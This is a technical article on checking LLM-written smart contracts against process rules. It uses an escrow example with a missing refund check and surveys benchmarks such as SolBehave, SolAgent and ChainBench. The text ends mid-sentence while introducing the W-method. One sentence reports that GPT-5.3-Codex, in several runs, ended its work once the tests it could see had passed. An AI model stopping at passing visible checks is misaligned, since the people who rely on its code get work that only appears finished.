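# Model checking LLM-written code against temporal process rules, and what it can certify that tests cannot

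## Process rules, temporal properties and code written by language models

Model checking is an automatic method for finding out whether a system can break a rule about its behaviour. A person supplies a model of the system and a rule written in a formal logic, and a program called a model checker searches every state the model can reach. Unless it runs out of time or memory, it either proves that the rule holds or gives a counterexample, a specific execution that breaks the rule. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed the method in the early 1980s. Engineers have applied it mostly to hardware, where the number of states is finite.

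Many rules worth checking in software describe a process. For example, a bank may pay out a loan only after someone has approved it, and a nurse may give a drug only after a doctor has signed for it. A process specification states which steps may, must or must not happen, and in what order. Large language models (LLMs) now write code that has to follow such specifications, and this code can compile, run and look reasonable while allowing a forbidden order of steps. In *SolBehave*, Delvecchio, Fantazzini and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models rewrite the functions of 250 real programs of this sort. Fewer than a third of the functions that compiled matched the originals under automated testing.

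### Smart contracts

Those 250 programs were smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and that grows only by adding new records. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for such programs, and its guide *Introduction to smart contracts* describes a contract as functions and stored data at a fixed address. A contract runs only when someone sends a transaction that calls one of its public functions. The function may then change the stored data or send money.

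Most Ethereum contracts are written in Solidity. Its statement `require(b)` checks a condition b, and if b is false the transaction reverts, which undoes all its effects, though the caller still pays the processing fee. Process rules in a contract therefore tend to take the form of `require` lines at the top of functions. Solidity has no construct for stating that one step must come after another. Eshghie, Ahrendt and colleagues (2023) note in *Capturing Smart Contract Design with DCR Graphs* that programmers have to implement roles, ordering and time in ordinary program code. If a programmer forgets one of these lines, the contract doesn't enforce the rule, and the compiler can't detect the omission.

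Such a slip is hard to undo, because nobody can edit a contract after deployment. The Ethereum guide *Upgrading smart contracts* covers several ways to prepare for this, including a common one called a proxy. Users call a fixed contract that holds the data and forwards each call to a second contract, and the developers can later redirect those calls to a new contract. Users then have to trust whoever holds that power, and the proxy mechanism can introduce flaws of its own. Without such preparation, the developers can only deploy a new contract and persuade everyone to move to it.

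Eshghie and colleagues observe that the roles in a smart contract typically have adversarial interests, whereas the participants in an ordinary business process share a goal. In *On LLM-Assisted Generation of Smart Contracts from Business Processes*, Stiehle, Weytjens and Weber (2025) call the blockchain "an unforgiving environment" and advise developers to assume that someone will exploit any weakness. Developers therefore also have to consider orders of calls that no honest customer would try.

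### An escrow contract with one missing check

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, and a smart contract can act as the third party. The documentation of Vyper, another contract language, includes a working example called *Safe Remote Purchases*. The seller deposits twice the price, the buyer pays the price plus a deposit of the same amount, and the contract pays everything out when the buyer confirms receipt. Three true-or-false variables track the sale's progress, and each function begins by checking them.

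A simpler escrow is enough to show what can go wrong. It has four flags, `paid`, `shipped`, `released` and `refunded`, which all start out false, and four functions:

| Function | Succeeds only if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `pay` | not paid | takes the price from the buyer; sets `paid` |
| `ship` | paid, not shipped, not refunded | sets `shipped` |
| `refund` | paid, not released, not refunded | returns the price to the buyer; sets `refunded` |
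| `confirm` | shipped, not released, not refunded | sends the price to the seller; sets `released` |

No function sets a flag back to false. The contract serves many orders, each with its own four flags, and keeps all the money in one balance. The example follows a single order. A real contract would also check who is calling, but the table omits this check because the fault does not depend on it. The flag `shipped` records only that someone called `ship`. A contract has no access to events outside the blockchain unless a person or a data service reports them, so a parcel can go missing without any flag changing.

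Now suppose that an LLM writes this contract and gets everything right except one line of `confirm`:

```solidity
function confirm() public {
    require(shipped);
    require(!released);
    // missing: require(!refunded);
    released = true;
    payable(seller).transfer(price);
}
```

The code compiles, and every line in it is correct. Researchers treat omissions like this as a realistic class of fault. In *HighGuard*, Eshghie, Artho and colleagues (2023) tried out a monitoring tool on faulty contracts. They made these from five sound contracts, including an escrow, by, for example, altering formulas and deleting `require` statements.

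### Two ways to write down a process

The missing line is a fault only relative to a statement of the intended process, which the code itself does not contain. Business analysts often express it as a diagram in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard graphical notation maintained by the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium. A BPMN diagram is a flowchart in which circles mark the start and end, rounded boxes are tasks, arrows give the order, and diamonds, called gateways, split the path into alternatives or parallel branches. According to OMG's *Business Process Model & Notation*, the notation is meant to be readable by business users and precise enough to translate into software.

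In BPMN, the escrow process starts with "pay", followed by a gateway that leads to either "refund" or "ship". After "ship", a second gateway leads to either "confirm" or "refund", and each branch then ends. The diagram shows every permitted path, and any sequence of steps that doesn't follow one is forbidden.

That can forbid too much. Hildebrandt and Mukkamala (2011), in *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs*, give an example from a Danish hospital. A doctor who prescribes medicine must sign afterwards, and must not sign an empty record. The obvious flowchart, "prescribe, then sign", obeys both rules, but it also rules out adding a second prescription before signing, to which nobody objects. Their alternative, the dynamic condition response graph or DCR graph, lists only the constraints between events and leaves every other order free. It uses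 four relations:

| Relation | Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A →• B | B cannot happen until A has happened | `pay` →• `ship` |
| Response | A •→ B | after A, B must happen at some later point | `pay` •→ `confirm` |
| Exclusion | A →% B | A takes B out of the process | `refund` →% `confirm` |
| Inclusion | A →+ B | A puts B back into the process | `enableSale` →+ purchase |

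The escrow does not need inclusion. The example in the last row comes from a graph that Delvecchio and colleagues show for GIFTO, a digital token whose owner can open and close its sale.

An excluded event cannot happen, it no longer blocks the events that had it as a condition, and any obligation to perform it lapses. This is why the constraint `pay` •→ `confirm` makes sense even though some orders end in a refund. After `pay`, `confirm` must happen unless `refund` excludes it.

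The state of a DCR graph, called its marking, consists of three sets: the events that have happened (Ex), the events still required (Re) and the events currently included (In). An event e can happen if it is in In and every included condition of e is in Ex. When e happens, Ex gains e; Re loses e and then gains the responses to e; In gains the events e includes and loses those it excludes. Hildebrandt and Mukkamala call a run accepting if no event stays included and required forever.

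The whole escrow can be written in this form. Its conditions are `pay` →• `ship`, `pay` →• `refund` and `ship` →• `confirm`, and its one response is `pay` •→ `confirm`. Every event excludes itself, so it happens at most once. In addition, `refund` excludes `ship` and `confirm`, and `confirm` excludes `refund`. After `pay` the marking is Ex = {pay}, Re = {confirm}, In = {ship, refund, confirm}. If `refund` comes next, In becomes empty. The event `confirm` stays in Re but is no longer required because it is excluded, so the run is accepting.

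### Transition systems and temporal logic

Underneath both notations lies the same mathematical object, a transition system: a set of states with the steps that lead from one to another. For a DCR graph the states are markings. For the escrow contract they are settings of the four flags, and the steps are successful calls. A trace is one sequence of steps or function calls, such as `pay`, `ship`, `confirm`. Four flags allow sixteen settings, but the correct contract can reach only six of them:

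- no flag set
- paid
- paid and shipped
- paid and refunded
- paid, shipped and refunded
- paid, shipped and released

A temporal property is a rule about how states or events follow one another over an execution. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, expresses such rules as formulas about a single execution, taken as an infinite sequence of states. (If people stop calling a contract, its last state simply repeats.) A system satisfies a formula when every one of its executions does. LTL adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→):

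- G φ, "always": φ holds now and in every later state.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or in some later state.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or in some later state, and φ holds in every state before that one.
- φ W ψ, "weak until": like "until", except that ψ may never come, in which case φ has to hold forever. In symbols, φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

With these the escrow's three rules take a precise form:

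| Rule | In words | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | No shipping before payment | ¬shipped W paid |
| R2 | After payment, the money is eventually released or refunded | G(paid → F(released ∨ refunded)) |
| R3 | The money is never both released and refunded | G ¬(released ∧ refunded) |

R1 needs the weak "until", because with the ordinary "until" an order that nobody ever paid for would break the rule even though nothing had gone wrong.

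R1 and R3 are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A finite trace can refute a safety property, because once both flags are true, no later call can undo the violation. R2 is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can refute it, because even if the buyer paid a year ago and the money has not moved, the refund may still come tomorrow.

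Whether a contract satisfies a liveness property can also depend on its callers. In Vyper's example, only the buyer can trigger the payout after a purchase. If the buyer never does, all the money stays locked in the contract, including the seller's deposit. The deposits give both sides a reason to finish the sale, but the code cannot force them to. The four-function escrow has a milder form of this weakness. Its `refund` function is always available from payment until the money leaves, but someone has to call it. R2 therefore holds only under a fairness assumption, an assumption that some step is not postponed forever. Here it is enough to assume that a refund that stays available will eventually happen.

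### The trace that pays out twice

The LLM's version of the contract satisfies R1, and it satisfies R2 under the same fairness assumption as the correct one. It breaks R3, and four calls are enough:

| Call | Flags set afterwards | Money |
|---|---|---|
| `pay` | paid | buyer pays in the price |
| `ship` | paid, shipped | none moves |
| `refund` | paid, shipped, refunded | contract returns the price to the buyer |
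| `confirm` | paid, shipped, refunded, released | contract sends the price to the seller |

The fourth call reverts in the correct contract but succeeds in the generated one, because `shipped` is true, `released` is false, and no line checks `refunded`. The generated contract has now received the price once and paid it out twice, the second time with other customers' money. If it held only this one payment, the last transfer would fail for lack of funds and the call would revert, so the fault might stay hidden until the contract had many users. A thief can act as both buyer and seller from two addresses and gain the full price on every round. Checking the caller's identity would not help, because each call comes from the right party.

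A reasonable set of tests misses this fault. Both versions of the contract behave identically on ordinary sales (`pay`, `ship`, `confirm` and `pay`, `refund`) and on the return of goods already sent (`pay`, `ship`, `refund`). A careful tester would also try to confirm an order after its refund, which the rule forbids, and might well write the shortest such test: `pay`, `refund`, `confirm`. The generated contract correctly rejects that last call, but only because nobody has shipped the goods. Of the 256 possible sequences of four calls to the four functions, only one exposes the fault. Delvecchio and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a toy vault contract, in which a missing balance check does harm only after someone has called a separate function to initialise the vault.

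If a model checker were given R3 and a faithful model of the generated code, it would return the four calls in the table as its counterexample. Suppose a developer restores the missing line, reruns the test suite and the model checker, and both report success. What can the developer conclude from each result?

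## Tests by trace replay and fuzzing of LLM-written contracts

The value of a passed test suite depends on which sequences of calls it contains and how the developer knows the right outcome of each. Researchers who evaluate LLM-written contracts have the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can read thousands of generated programs by hand. They mostly use trace replay, which feeds recorded or generated call sequences to a program and compares the outcomes with those expected. The expected outcomes can come from a process diagram or from a contract already in use.

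### Replaying traces from a process diagram

Stiehle and colleagues started from BPMN choreographies, diagrams in which each task is an exchange between participants that one named participant initiates. Students, researchers and teachers had drawn 4,096 of them on an academic modelling platform between 2011 and 2021. Of these, 1,427 were usable, and the benchmark takes a sample of 165. Most are small, with an average of six tasks and one gateway that chooses between branches. The largest has 24 tasks and ten gateways.

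Each language model received a machine-readable diagram with a prompt asking for a Solidity contract. The contract had to enforce the order of tasks, let only a task's initiator perform it, and choose between branches automatically using stored data. The prompt included one or two worked examples. Each model answered once per prompt, without feedback from a compiler or a test.

Stiehle and colleagues extended Chorpiler, a rule-based contract generator, to produce the test traces. It converts a diagram into a Petri net, a formal model in which tokens move between places and determine which tasks can happen next. Running the net repeatedly produces conforming traces, which are complete runs that the diagram permits. Loops and parallel branches can make the full set unmanageably large, so the researchers stopped at 2,500 per process. To make a non-conforming trace, the tool picks a conforming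 one at random and alters it. Each process got 50 of these. Sometimes the diagram also permits the altered trace. The tool checks for this by comparing altered traces with the list of conforming ones, but a list cut off at 2,500 is incomplete, so someone has to remove the remaining permitted traces by hand.

A program then sends each trace to the generated contract, one call at a time, on a simulated blockchain. The contract accepts a trace if every call changes the contract's state and the trace reaches the end of the process.

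| | Contract accepts the trace | Contract rejects a call or never reaches the end |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming trace | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Non-conforming trace | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted traces that the diagram permits. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of permitted traces that the contract accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). A contract that handles every trace correctly scores 1.

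The diagram for the faulty escrow contract permits three complete traces: `pay`, `ship`, `confirm`; `pay`, `ship`, `refund`; and `pay`, `refund`. The contract accepts all three, so its recall is 1. It also accepts one forbidden trace, `pay`, `ship`, `refund`, `confirm`, which is an ordinary sale with a refund inserted. The contract gets a perfect score unless that trace is among the 50 non-conforming ones, in which case it has three true positives and one false positive, and its F1 is 6/7, or about 0.86.

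Stiehle and colleagues averaged the F1 scores over all 165 processes:

| Model | F1, one example | F1, two examples | Compiles, one example | Compiles, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.862 | 0.853 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.797 | 0.696 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.648 | 0.581 | 97.0% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.580 | 0.669 | 99.4% | 97.6% |
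| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.475 | 0.431 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.399 | 0.370 | 90.4% | 97.0% |

Nearly all of the code compiled, including code from models whose contracts handled traces badly. The second example helped only DeepSeek-V3. The experiment ran from 11 to 13 June 2025, so the scores apply to the models available then.

Stiehle and colleagues don't consider even the best of these scores good enough. They argue that even if better models raised the average F1 to 98%, which would be impressive in many fields, a 2% error rate could still lead to serious losses because the contracts handle money and can't be altered. They see no way around this with current LLM architectures, and suggest rigorously checking generated code against formal specifications, or with theorem provers, before anyone considers using it.

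If anything, the scoring strengthens their case against 98%. In a process with 2,500 conforming traces, a contract that enforced nothing and accepted every trace, including all 50 forbidden ones, would score 5,000/5,050, or 0.99, which is above the hypothetical average. Most of the sampled diagrams are probably too simple to have that many traces, so this distortion should be limited to processes with loops or parallel branches. The scoring also gives a contract credit for stopping a forbidden trace after the forbidden step has taken place. If a contract lets a seller ship before payment and then rejects the next call, the trace counts as a true negative.

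The evidence for the claim about LLM architectures is weaker, because the experiment measured single attempts. A developer would normally let a model see compiler errors and failed tests and try again.

### Comparing a generated contract with an original

Most contracts have no process diagram to supply the expected outcomes, so Delvecchio and colleagues used the original contract as the reference. They collected 8,360 Ethereum contracts with public source code and at least 200 transactions. They kept the 250 that reproduced at least 80% of their early history when redeployed and had 1 to 20 functions that can change stored data.

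The researchers deleted the function bodies and original comments from each contract and added a newly generated description of every public function. A model then filled in the bodies one at a time. The researchers kept the modifiers, which are reusable checks that run before a function's body. A typical modifier lets only the contract's owner call a function, so the models didn't have to write many of the caller checks themselves. Each of the seven models produced ten versions of every contract and had one chance to repair each version that failed to compile.

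Delvecchio and colleagues then compared the generated versions with the originals in three ways. Differential fuzzing searches for inputs on which a generated function and its original differ. Historical replay repeats the transactions that real users sent. DCR-guided replay creates new sequences from a DCR graph of the contract. The last two columns of the table below count the contracts for which at least one generated version differed from the original on at least one call.

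| Model | Versions that compile after repair | Functions equivalent under fuzzing | Contracts diverging in historical replay | Contracts diverging in DCR-guided replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.7% | 33.4% | 2 of 234 | 5 of 174 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.3% | 35.5% | 29 of 214 | 20 of 157 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 61.8% | 26.6% | 38 of 183 | 18 of 125 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 57.9% | 18.8% | 25 of 169 | 16 of 127 |
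| Ornith-35B | 52.1% | 16.9% | 41 of 193 | 23 of 140 |
| Codestral-22B | 39.9% | 9.3% | 46 of 159 | 50 of 115 |
| Devstral-24B | 26.4% | 2.0% | 38 of 122 | 29 of 85 |

In the top row, replay and fuzzing give very different results. Gemma-4-31B's contracts agreed with the originals on 99.6% of historical calls, but two thirds of its functions failed under fuzzing.

These are fairly small open-weight models, run in compressed form on a single graphics card. The contracts are small too. In a separate trial, the average compile rate fell from 72% for contracts with one to five functions to 41% for those with 16 to 20, and to below 13% beyond 25. Delvecchio and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to multi-step financial contracts, where they expect ordering faults to matter most.

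### Fuzzing one function at a time

Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. Delvecchio and colleagues took their fuzzing method from SolBench, an earlier benchmark that applied differential fuzzing to 7,604 contracts. SolBench places each generated function inside an otherwise original contract, but they tested contracts in which a model had written every function, as a developer would deploy them.

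For each function, a test contract deploys the original and generated versions and passes the same arguments to both. The two calls must either both succeed or both revert, and if they succeed, they must return the same data. The fuzzer Echidna tries up to 10,000 calls to find arguments that break this agreement. If it finds none, the function counts as equivalent.

Pooled over all models, 31.4% of the function bodies that compiled were equivalent. This overstates how well the typical model did, since the plain average of the seven rates in the table is about 20%. However, a failure under fuzzing isn't always a practical problem, because Echidna can use arguments that no real user would send.

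The test calls only one function, repeatedly. For the escrow's `confirm`, it would deploy both versions and call `confirm` on each. Nobody would have paid or shipped, so both versions would revert every time, and the test would report the faulty function as equivalent.

This limitation had little visible effect in the experiment, where only one of the contracts that went through all three kinds of test passed the fuzzing and then failed a replay test. But this is a count of contracts, and a contract can have several faults. A contract fails the fuzzing if one function in one of its generated versions disagrees with the original on one input, so a contract with an ordering fault may fail for an unrelated reason. Once a developer had repaired the unrelated differences, the contract would pass the fuzzing with the ordering fault still in it.

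### Replaying real transactions

Because a blockchain keeps its whole history, researchers can replay real users' transactions. Delvecchio and colleagues deployed new copies of each original contract and its generated versions, sent them the original's first 1,000 recorded transactions in order, and compared which calls succeeded and which reverted. For six of the seven models, between 13% and 31% of the generated contracts diverged from the originals.

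These percentages don't give the chance that a single generated contract is faulty. A contract counts as divergent if any of up to ten versions disagrees even once, which raises the figure. Comparing only success and failure lowers it, because a `confirm` that succeeds but pays the wrong amount looks the same as a correct one. Delvecchio and colleagues also recorded processing costs, logged events and some of the visible data. These exposed no further divergent contracts in their benchmark, so the undercounting may be minor in practice.

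*SolContractEval* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took historical replay from an earlier benchmark. It had six models write 124 contracts from descriptions by experienced developers, with the function signatures and stored variables already in place. It too replayed the first 1,000 transactions, and it required return values, events and key stored data to match, as well as success or failure. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced code that compiled in 85% of cases and passed in 41%.

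Ye and colleagues also had the models write one function at a time, with the rest of the original contract in view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 80% of the functions right, and in 66% of the contracts every function passed. It did much worse when it wrote whole contracts, which Ye and colleagues attribute to inconsistencies between functions that a model writes together. Such inconsistencies are a serious weakness in process code, because a rule such as "never both released and refunded" depends on several functions setting and checking the same flags.

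Trace replay tests only calls that people have already tried. On average, the replayed transactions in Delvecchio and colleagues' benchmark called 55.7% of a contract's state-changing functions. Replay would expose the escrow fault only if someone had shipped an order, refunded it and then tried to confirm it, leaving a record of a call that the original contract rejected. Honest customers have little reason to do this, and although a thief might have tried it and failed, a developer can't count on that.

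### Replay guided by a DCR graph

DCR-guided replay, the main new idea in Delvecchio and colleagues' work, is meant to reach states that users never brought about. An LLM reads the original contract's source code and writes a DCR graph, with an event for each state-changing function or branch of one, and relations between the events. Some relations have a guard, a condition on the stored data that must be true for the relation to apply. The LLM also proposes arguments for each call.

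A conventional algorithm then builds the test sequences:

1. It deploys a fresh copy of the original contract and resets the graph's marking.
2. It reads the contract's data, works out which guards hold, and lists the events that the graph currently allows.
3. It picks one of them. It usually prefers an event that the process still requires, then one that other events are waiting for, and otherwise favours events it has rarely tried or that have often succeeded.
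4. It makes the call on the original. If the call succeeds, it adds the call to the sequence and updates the marking. If the call reverts, it throws the call away.
5. When no event can run, it starts again from a fresh copy, until it has 1,000 successful calls.

The generated versions then receive the same calls, and any call that reverts on one of them is a divergence.

How much these tests can check depends partly on the quality of the graphs. One annotator, a co-author who helped design the DCR formalism, checked 200 relations that Gemma-4-31B had extracted from 30 contracts and noted the relations it had missed. Precision is the share of extracted relations that the source code supports, and recall is the share of the code's relations that the model found.

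| Relation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Response | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Inclusion | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Exclusion | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| All | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The model was most accurate on conditions, which do the most to determine the order of calls. Its errors with inclusion and exclusion followed patterns. For example, when a user had to grant a permission before a transfer, the model tended to report that the grant put the transfer back into the process, although the transfer had never been removed. Such mistakes add constraints that don't exist, so the algorithm tries fewer call orders than it could.

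A bad graph has a limited effect on the verdicts because the algorithm tries every call on the original contract before using it. When Delvecchio and colleagues reran the comparison with Gemma-4-31B's graphs for all models, the number of contracts that only DCR-guided replay caught changed by at most two per model.

The sequences called between 33.6% and 47.3% of a contract's state-changing functions on average, depending on which model drew the graphs, which is less than historical replay managed. With the best graphs, however, DCR-guided replay called 311 functions that no replayed transaction had touched, typically setup and administrative functions reserved for the owner. It missed 511 that historical replay reached, often because the proposed arguments never satisfied the contract's checks. For 32 of the 250 contracts, every attempted call failed and no sequence resulted. For every model,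 DCR-guided replay caught some contracts that had passed historical replay, from 3 for Gemma-4-31B to 17 for Codestral-22B.

The method would still pass the faulty escrow. After `pay`, the graph requires `confirm`, which can't run until `ship` has, so the algorithm will usually call `ship` and then `confirm`. Sometimes it will choose `refund`, which excludes `confirm`, so the algorithm never calls `confirm` after a refund. Even if the LLM had left that exclusion out of the graph, the original contract would reject the call and step 4 would discard it. The one trace that pays out twice therefore can't get into the test set. Function coverage would still be 100%, because the permitted sequences call all four functions.

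Delvecchio and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences can't catch a generated contract that accepts a call the original rejects. The sequences therefore miss their own vault example, in which the original refuses an excessive withdrawal and the generated version carries it out. The algorithm discarded 44,019 of 256,923 attempted calls. They didn't replay these because the LLM had proposed unsuitable arguments for many of them, and they didn't want to blame the generated contracts for failures with no other cause. This seems overcautious, since a badly formed call that both versions reject wouldn't count against the generated contract, and one that only the original rejects would show a real difference. They logged the discarded calls and name such negative tests as future work.

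Stiehle and colleagues' 50 non-conforming traces are negative tests of this sort, and they could expose the escrow fault if the right alteration were among them. But they require a diagram, which the 250 Ethereum contracts lack. Comparing a generated contract with an original also treats the original's mistakes as correct, so a version that repairs a fault counts as divergent and one that copies it passes.

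### Results for newer models

Scores for frontier models are harder to compare, because each benchmark sets a different task. *SolEval* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on writing 1,125 functions from nine code repositories and checked the results with unit tests and fuzzing. With ten attempts per function, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved only 26.3%.

*SolAgent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) turned those functions into a harder benchmark of 81 whole files with 1,188 tests, and tried newer models. On their own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25.6% of the tests and GPT-5.1 passed 18.3%. Chen and colleagues then put each model in a loop that compiled the code, ran the tests, searched for known security flaws with an analysis tool, and returned the results to the model for another attempt. The pass rates rose to 64.4% and 54.7%.

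Feedback helps a great deal, so single attempts understate what a model can do with ordinary tools, but most of the gain came from getting code to compile. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of files that compiled rose from 40% to 95%, while the average pass rate within compiled files stayed at 77% to 78%. The additional files may well have been harder, so the models could have become somewhat better at program logic without raising that average. The loop also appears to have used the same tests that determined the final score, so 64.4% is probably optimistic for requirements that no test covers.

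The errors that remain are often omissions, like the escrow's missing line. *Beyond Code Similarity* (2025) found that only 20% to 26% of contracts generated without examples behaved identically to the originals under testing. The generated code was simpler than the originals, often because the models had left out validation logic. Frontier models still made this kind of omission about six months later, when the payments company Circle tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and others in *ChainBench* (2026), a benchmark it built with the contract developer OpenZeppelin. It has 42 tasks in several contract languages, and a model gets credit only if its code passes every test. The models did well on tasks rated easy or medium and poorly on hard ones, such as writing a complete contract from a specification. Circle reports that their code generally worked but commonly lacked a security-relevant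 detail, such as a guard on initialisation or a check against a blocklist. In several runs with a generic control program, GPT-5.3-Codex ended its work as soon as the tests it could see had passed.

The largest of these test sets comes from *SCDBench* (Qin, Song and Gervais, 2026), which measures decompilation. Models were given the compiled form of 600 Ethereum contracts and asked to reconstruct the Solidity source, so a low score is weak evidence of how well a model writes a contract from a specification. The best frontier model, in a comparison that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3-Codex, reconstructed 42 of the 600 perfectly. To judge the results, Qin and colleagues generated 227,383 test cases for 14,553 functions, which together ran 77.8% of the original code. They compared return values, logged events and changes to stored data, and they caution that passing every case doesn't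 prove two contracts equivalent. Each case starts from a freshly deployed contract and makes at most one preparatory call before the call it measures. The escrow's second payout needs three preparatory calls, so no test of this form can reach it.

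## What a passed test suite proves

Suppose a generated contract passes all 2,500 tests. What the tester can conclude about the contract depends on how they chose the tests and what else they know about it.

### A bound on the failure rate

The simplest conclusion is statistical. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

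(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 2,500 tests pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.12%, or about one failure in 830 uses. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty runs of 2,500 tests would finish without a failure.

The bound shrinks so slowly that a developer who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million needs three million passing tests. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that the amount of testing needed for life-critical software is infeasible.

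The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the distribution of real use. Traces generated from a process diagram aren't drawn from that distribution, because they reflect what the diagram permits, not how often customers do it. Replayed transactions come from real use, but they aren't independent, because each call acts on the state left by earlier calls. If 1,000 transactions form a single history, counting them as one test is safer, and one passed test rules out only failure rates above 95%. The bound also fails if a model has already used the same tests to correct its code, because the code then fits those tests better than it fits new ones.

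The bound limits how often failures occur only when people use the contract as they did in the sample, and attackers don't. A thief who has read the code chooses the one sequence that fails and repeats it. Even if the faulty escrow contract never fails for honest customers, it loses money to the first thief who tries that sequence.

### How many orders there are

Parallel branches make it impractical for a tester to avoid statistics by trying every order of steps, even for small processes. If k tasks can happen in any order, there are k! possible orders. Seven tasks have 5,040, about twice the BPMN benchmark's limit of 2,500 traces, and ten have 3,628,800.

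The number of possible traces also grows when customers use the same contract at the same time. If each of c customers makes three calls in a fixed order, their calls can interleave in (3c)!/6^c ways, which is 20 for two customers and about 4.4 × 10^24 for ten. A loop with no limit on its repetitions makes the set of traces infinite.

Most of these orders should leave the program in the same state. A correct program needs to track only which of the ten parallel tasks have finished, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 states. A tester who knew that the program tracked nothing else would need far fewer traces. But a faulty program's behavior may also depend on the order in which the tasks finished, and a tester who sees only its responses can't rule this out.

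### Permitted traces can't reveal a missing check

The escrow process has no loops or parallel branches, so a tester can try every complete trace that it permits. The faulty contract passes all three of them:

| Trace | Correct contract | Faulty contract |
|---|---|---|
| `pay`, `ship`, `confirm` | every call succeeds | every call succeeds |
| `pay`, `ship`, `refund` | every call succeeds | every call succeeds |
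| `pay`, `refund` | every call succeeds | every call succeeds |
| `pay`, `refund`, `confirm` | `confirm` reverts | `confirm` reverts |
| `pay`, `ship`, `refund`, `confirm` | `confirm` reverts | `confirm` succeeds |

More tests of the first kind wouldn't catch a missing `require` line in any contract, because deleting the line can only make a function accept more calls. Any call that succeeds on the correct contract also succeeds without the line, with the same effect, so a trace containing only such calls runs identically on both versions, and only a negative test can expose the omission.

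Negative tests needn't take much effort. Suppose a tester keeps calling the four functions at random and checks after every call that the contract hasn't both released and refunded the money (rule R3). After `pay`, the next call to succeed is equally likely to be `ship` or `refund`, and after `ship` it is equally likely to be `refund` or `confirm`. If `refund` follows `ship`, the next `confirm` pays out a second time, provided the contract holds enough money from other orders. A long random sequence therefore exposes the fault with a probability close to one in four. The tester must have written down the rule, but doesn't have to think of a sequence that breaks it.

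### Rules that no finite run can settle

Even this method cannot detect a violation of rule R2, because R2 is a liveness property and no finite trace can refute one. The theory of run-time monitoring makes this limit precise. Like a test, a monitor checks a temporal property of a running system using only the part of the execution observed so far.

In the three-valued logic LTL₃, the verdict on a finite prefix of an execution is "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. Prefixes with the verdict "true" are good and those with "false" are bad. A prefix is ugly if it has no verdict yet and no further observation can ever produce one. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines a property as monitorable if a verdict always remains possible, which means that it has no ugly prefixes. For a tester who knows nothing about the contract's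 inner workings, the escrow's three rules come out differently:

| Rule | A finite run can confirm it | A finite run can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no shipping before payment | yes, once payment has come first | yes, once shipping has come first |
| R2: after payment, eventual release or refund | no | no |
| R3: never both released and refunded | no | yes, once both flags are set |

R2 has the same form as "every request is eventually acknowledged", which *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses to show that some properties never get a verdict. Any finite prefix can be followed by endless requests and no acknowledgements, which breaks the rule, or by endless acknowledgements, which satisfies it. The verdict therefore stays at "?" forever.

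Some properties fall between these extremes because a monitor can settle them only if the run begins in certain ways. For example, an approval at the second step confirms "either the second step is an approval, or requests keep recurring forever", but after any other second step, no further observation can decide it. Amjad and colleagues call such properties weakly monitorable. Developers usually discard non-monitorable properties, although *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows that a monitor can still verify some of them in part.

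Knowing how the system behaves can change the verdict, and Bollig defines monitorability for a property together with a system. In the escrow, for example, flags never go back to false, so for a single order the trace `pay`, `refund` permanently confirms R2. But the contract keeps accepting orders, and a later one could still get stuck, so no finite run can confirm R2 for all orders.

A developer who needs a testable rule can add a deadline. "Released or refunded within 30 days of payment" is a safety property, and a test can expose a violation by advancing a simulated clock. It is also stricter than R2, and the escrow as written doesn't satisfy it, because nothing forces anyone to call `refund` in time.

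### Test suites that prove equivalence

With a suitable assumption, a finite test suite can prove that a program behaves correctly on infinitely many inputs. The theory deals with finite state machines, which are transition systems that have finitely many states and answer each input with an output. Testers compare a specification, whose states they know, with an implementation, whose states they can't see.

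Without an assumption about those hidden states, no finite suite is enough. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, an implementation may behave correctly for N inputs and fail on the next one. The tester therefore has to choose a fault domain, a set of machines that the implementation might be. The classic choice is all machines with at most m states.

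For this fault domain, M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently found a construction now known as the W-method. If the specification has n states, the implementation may have k = m − n extra ones. Each test joins three pieces:

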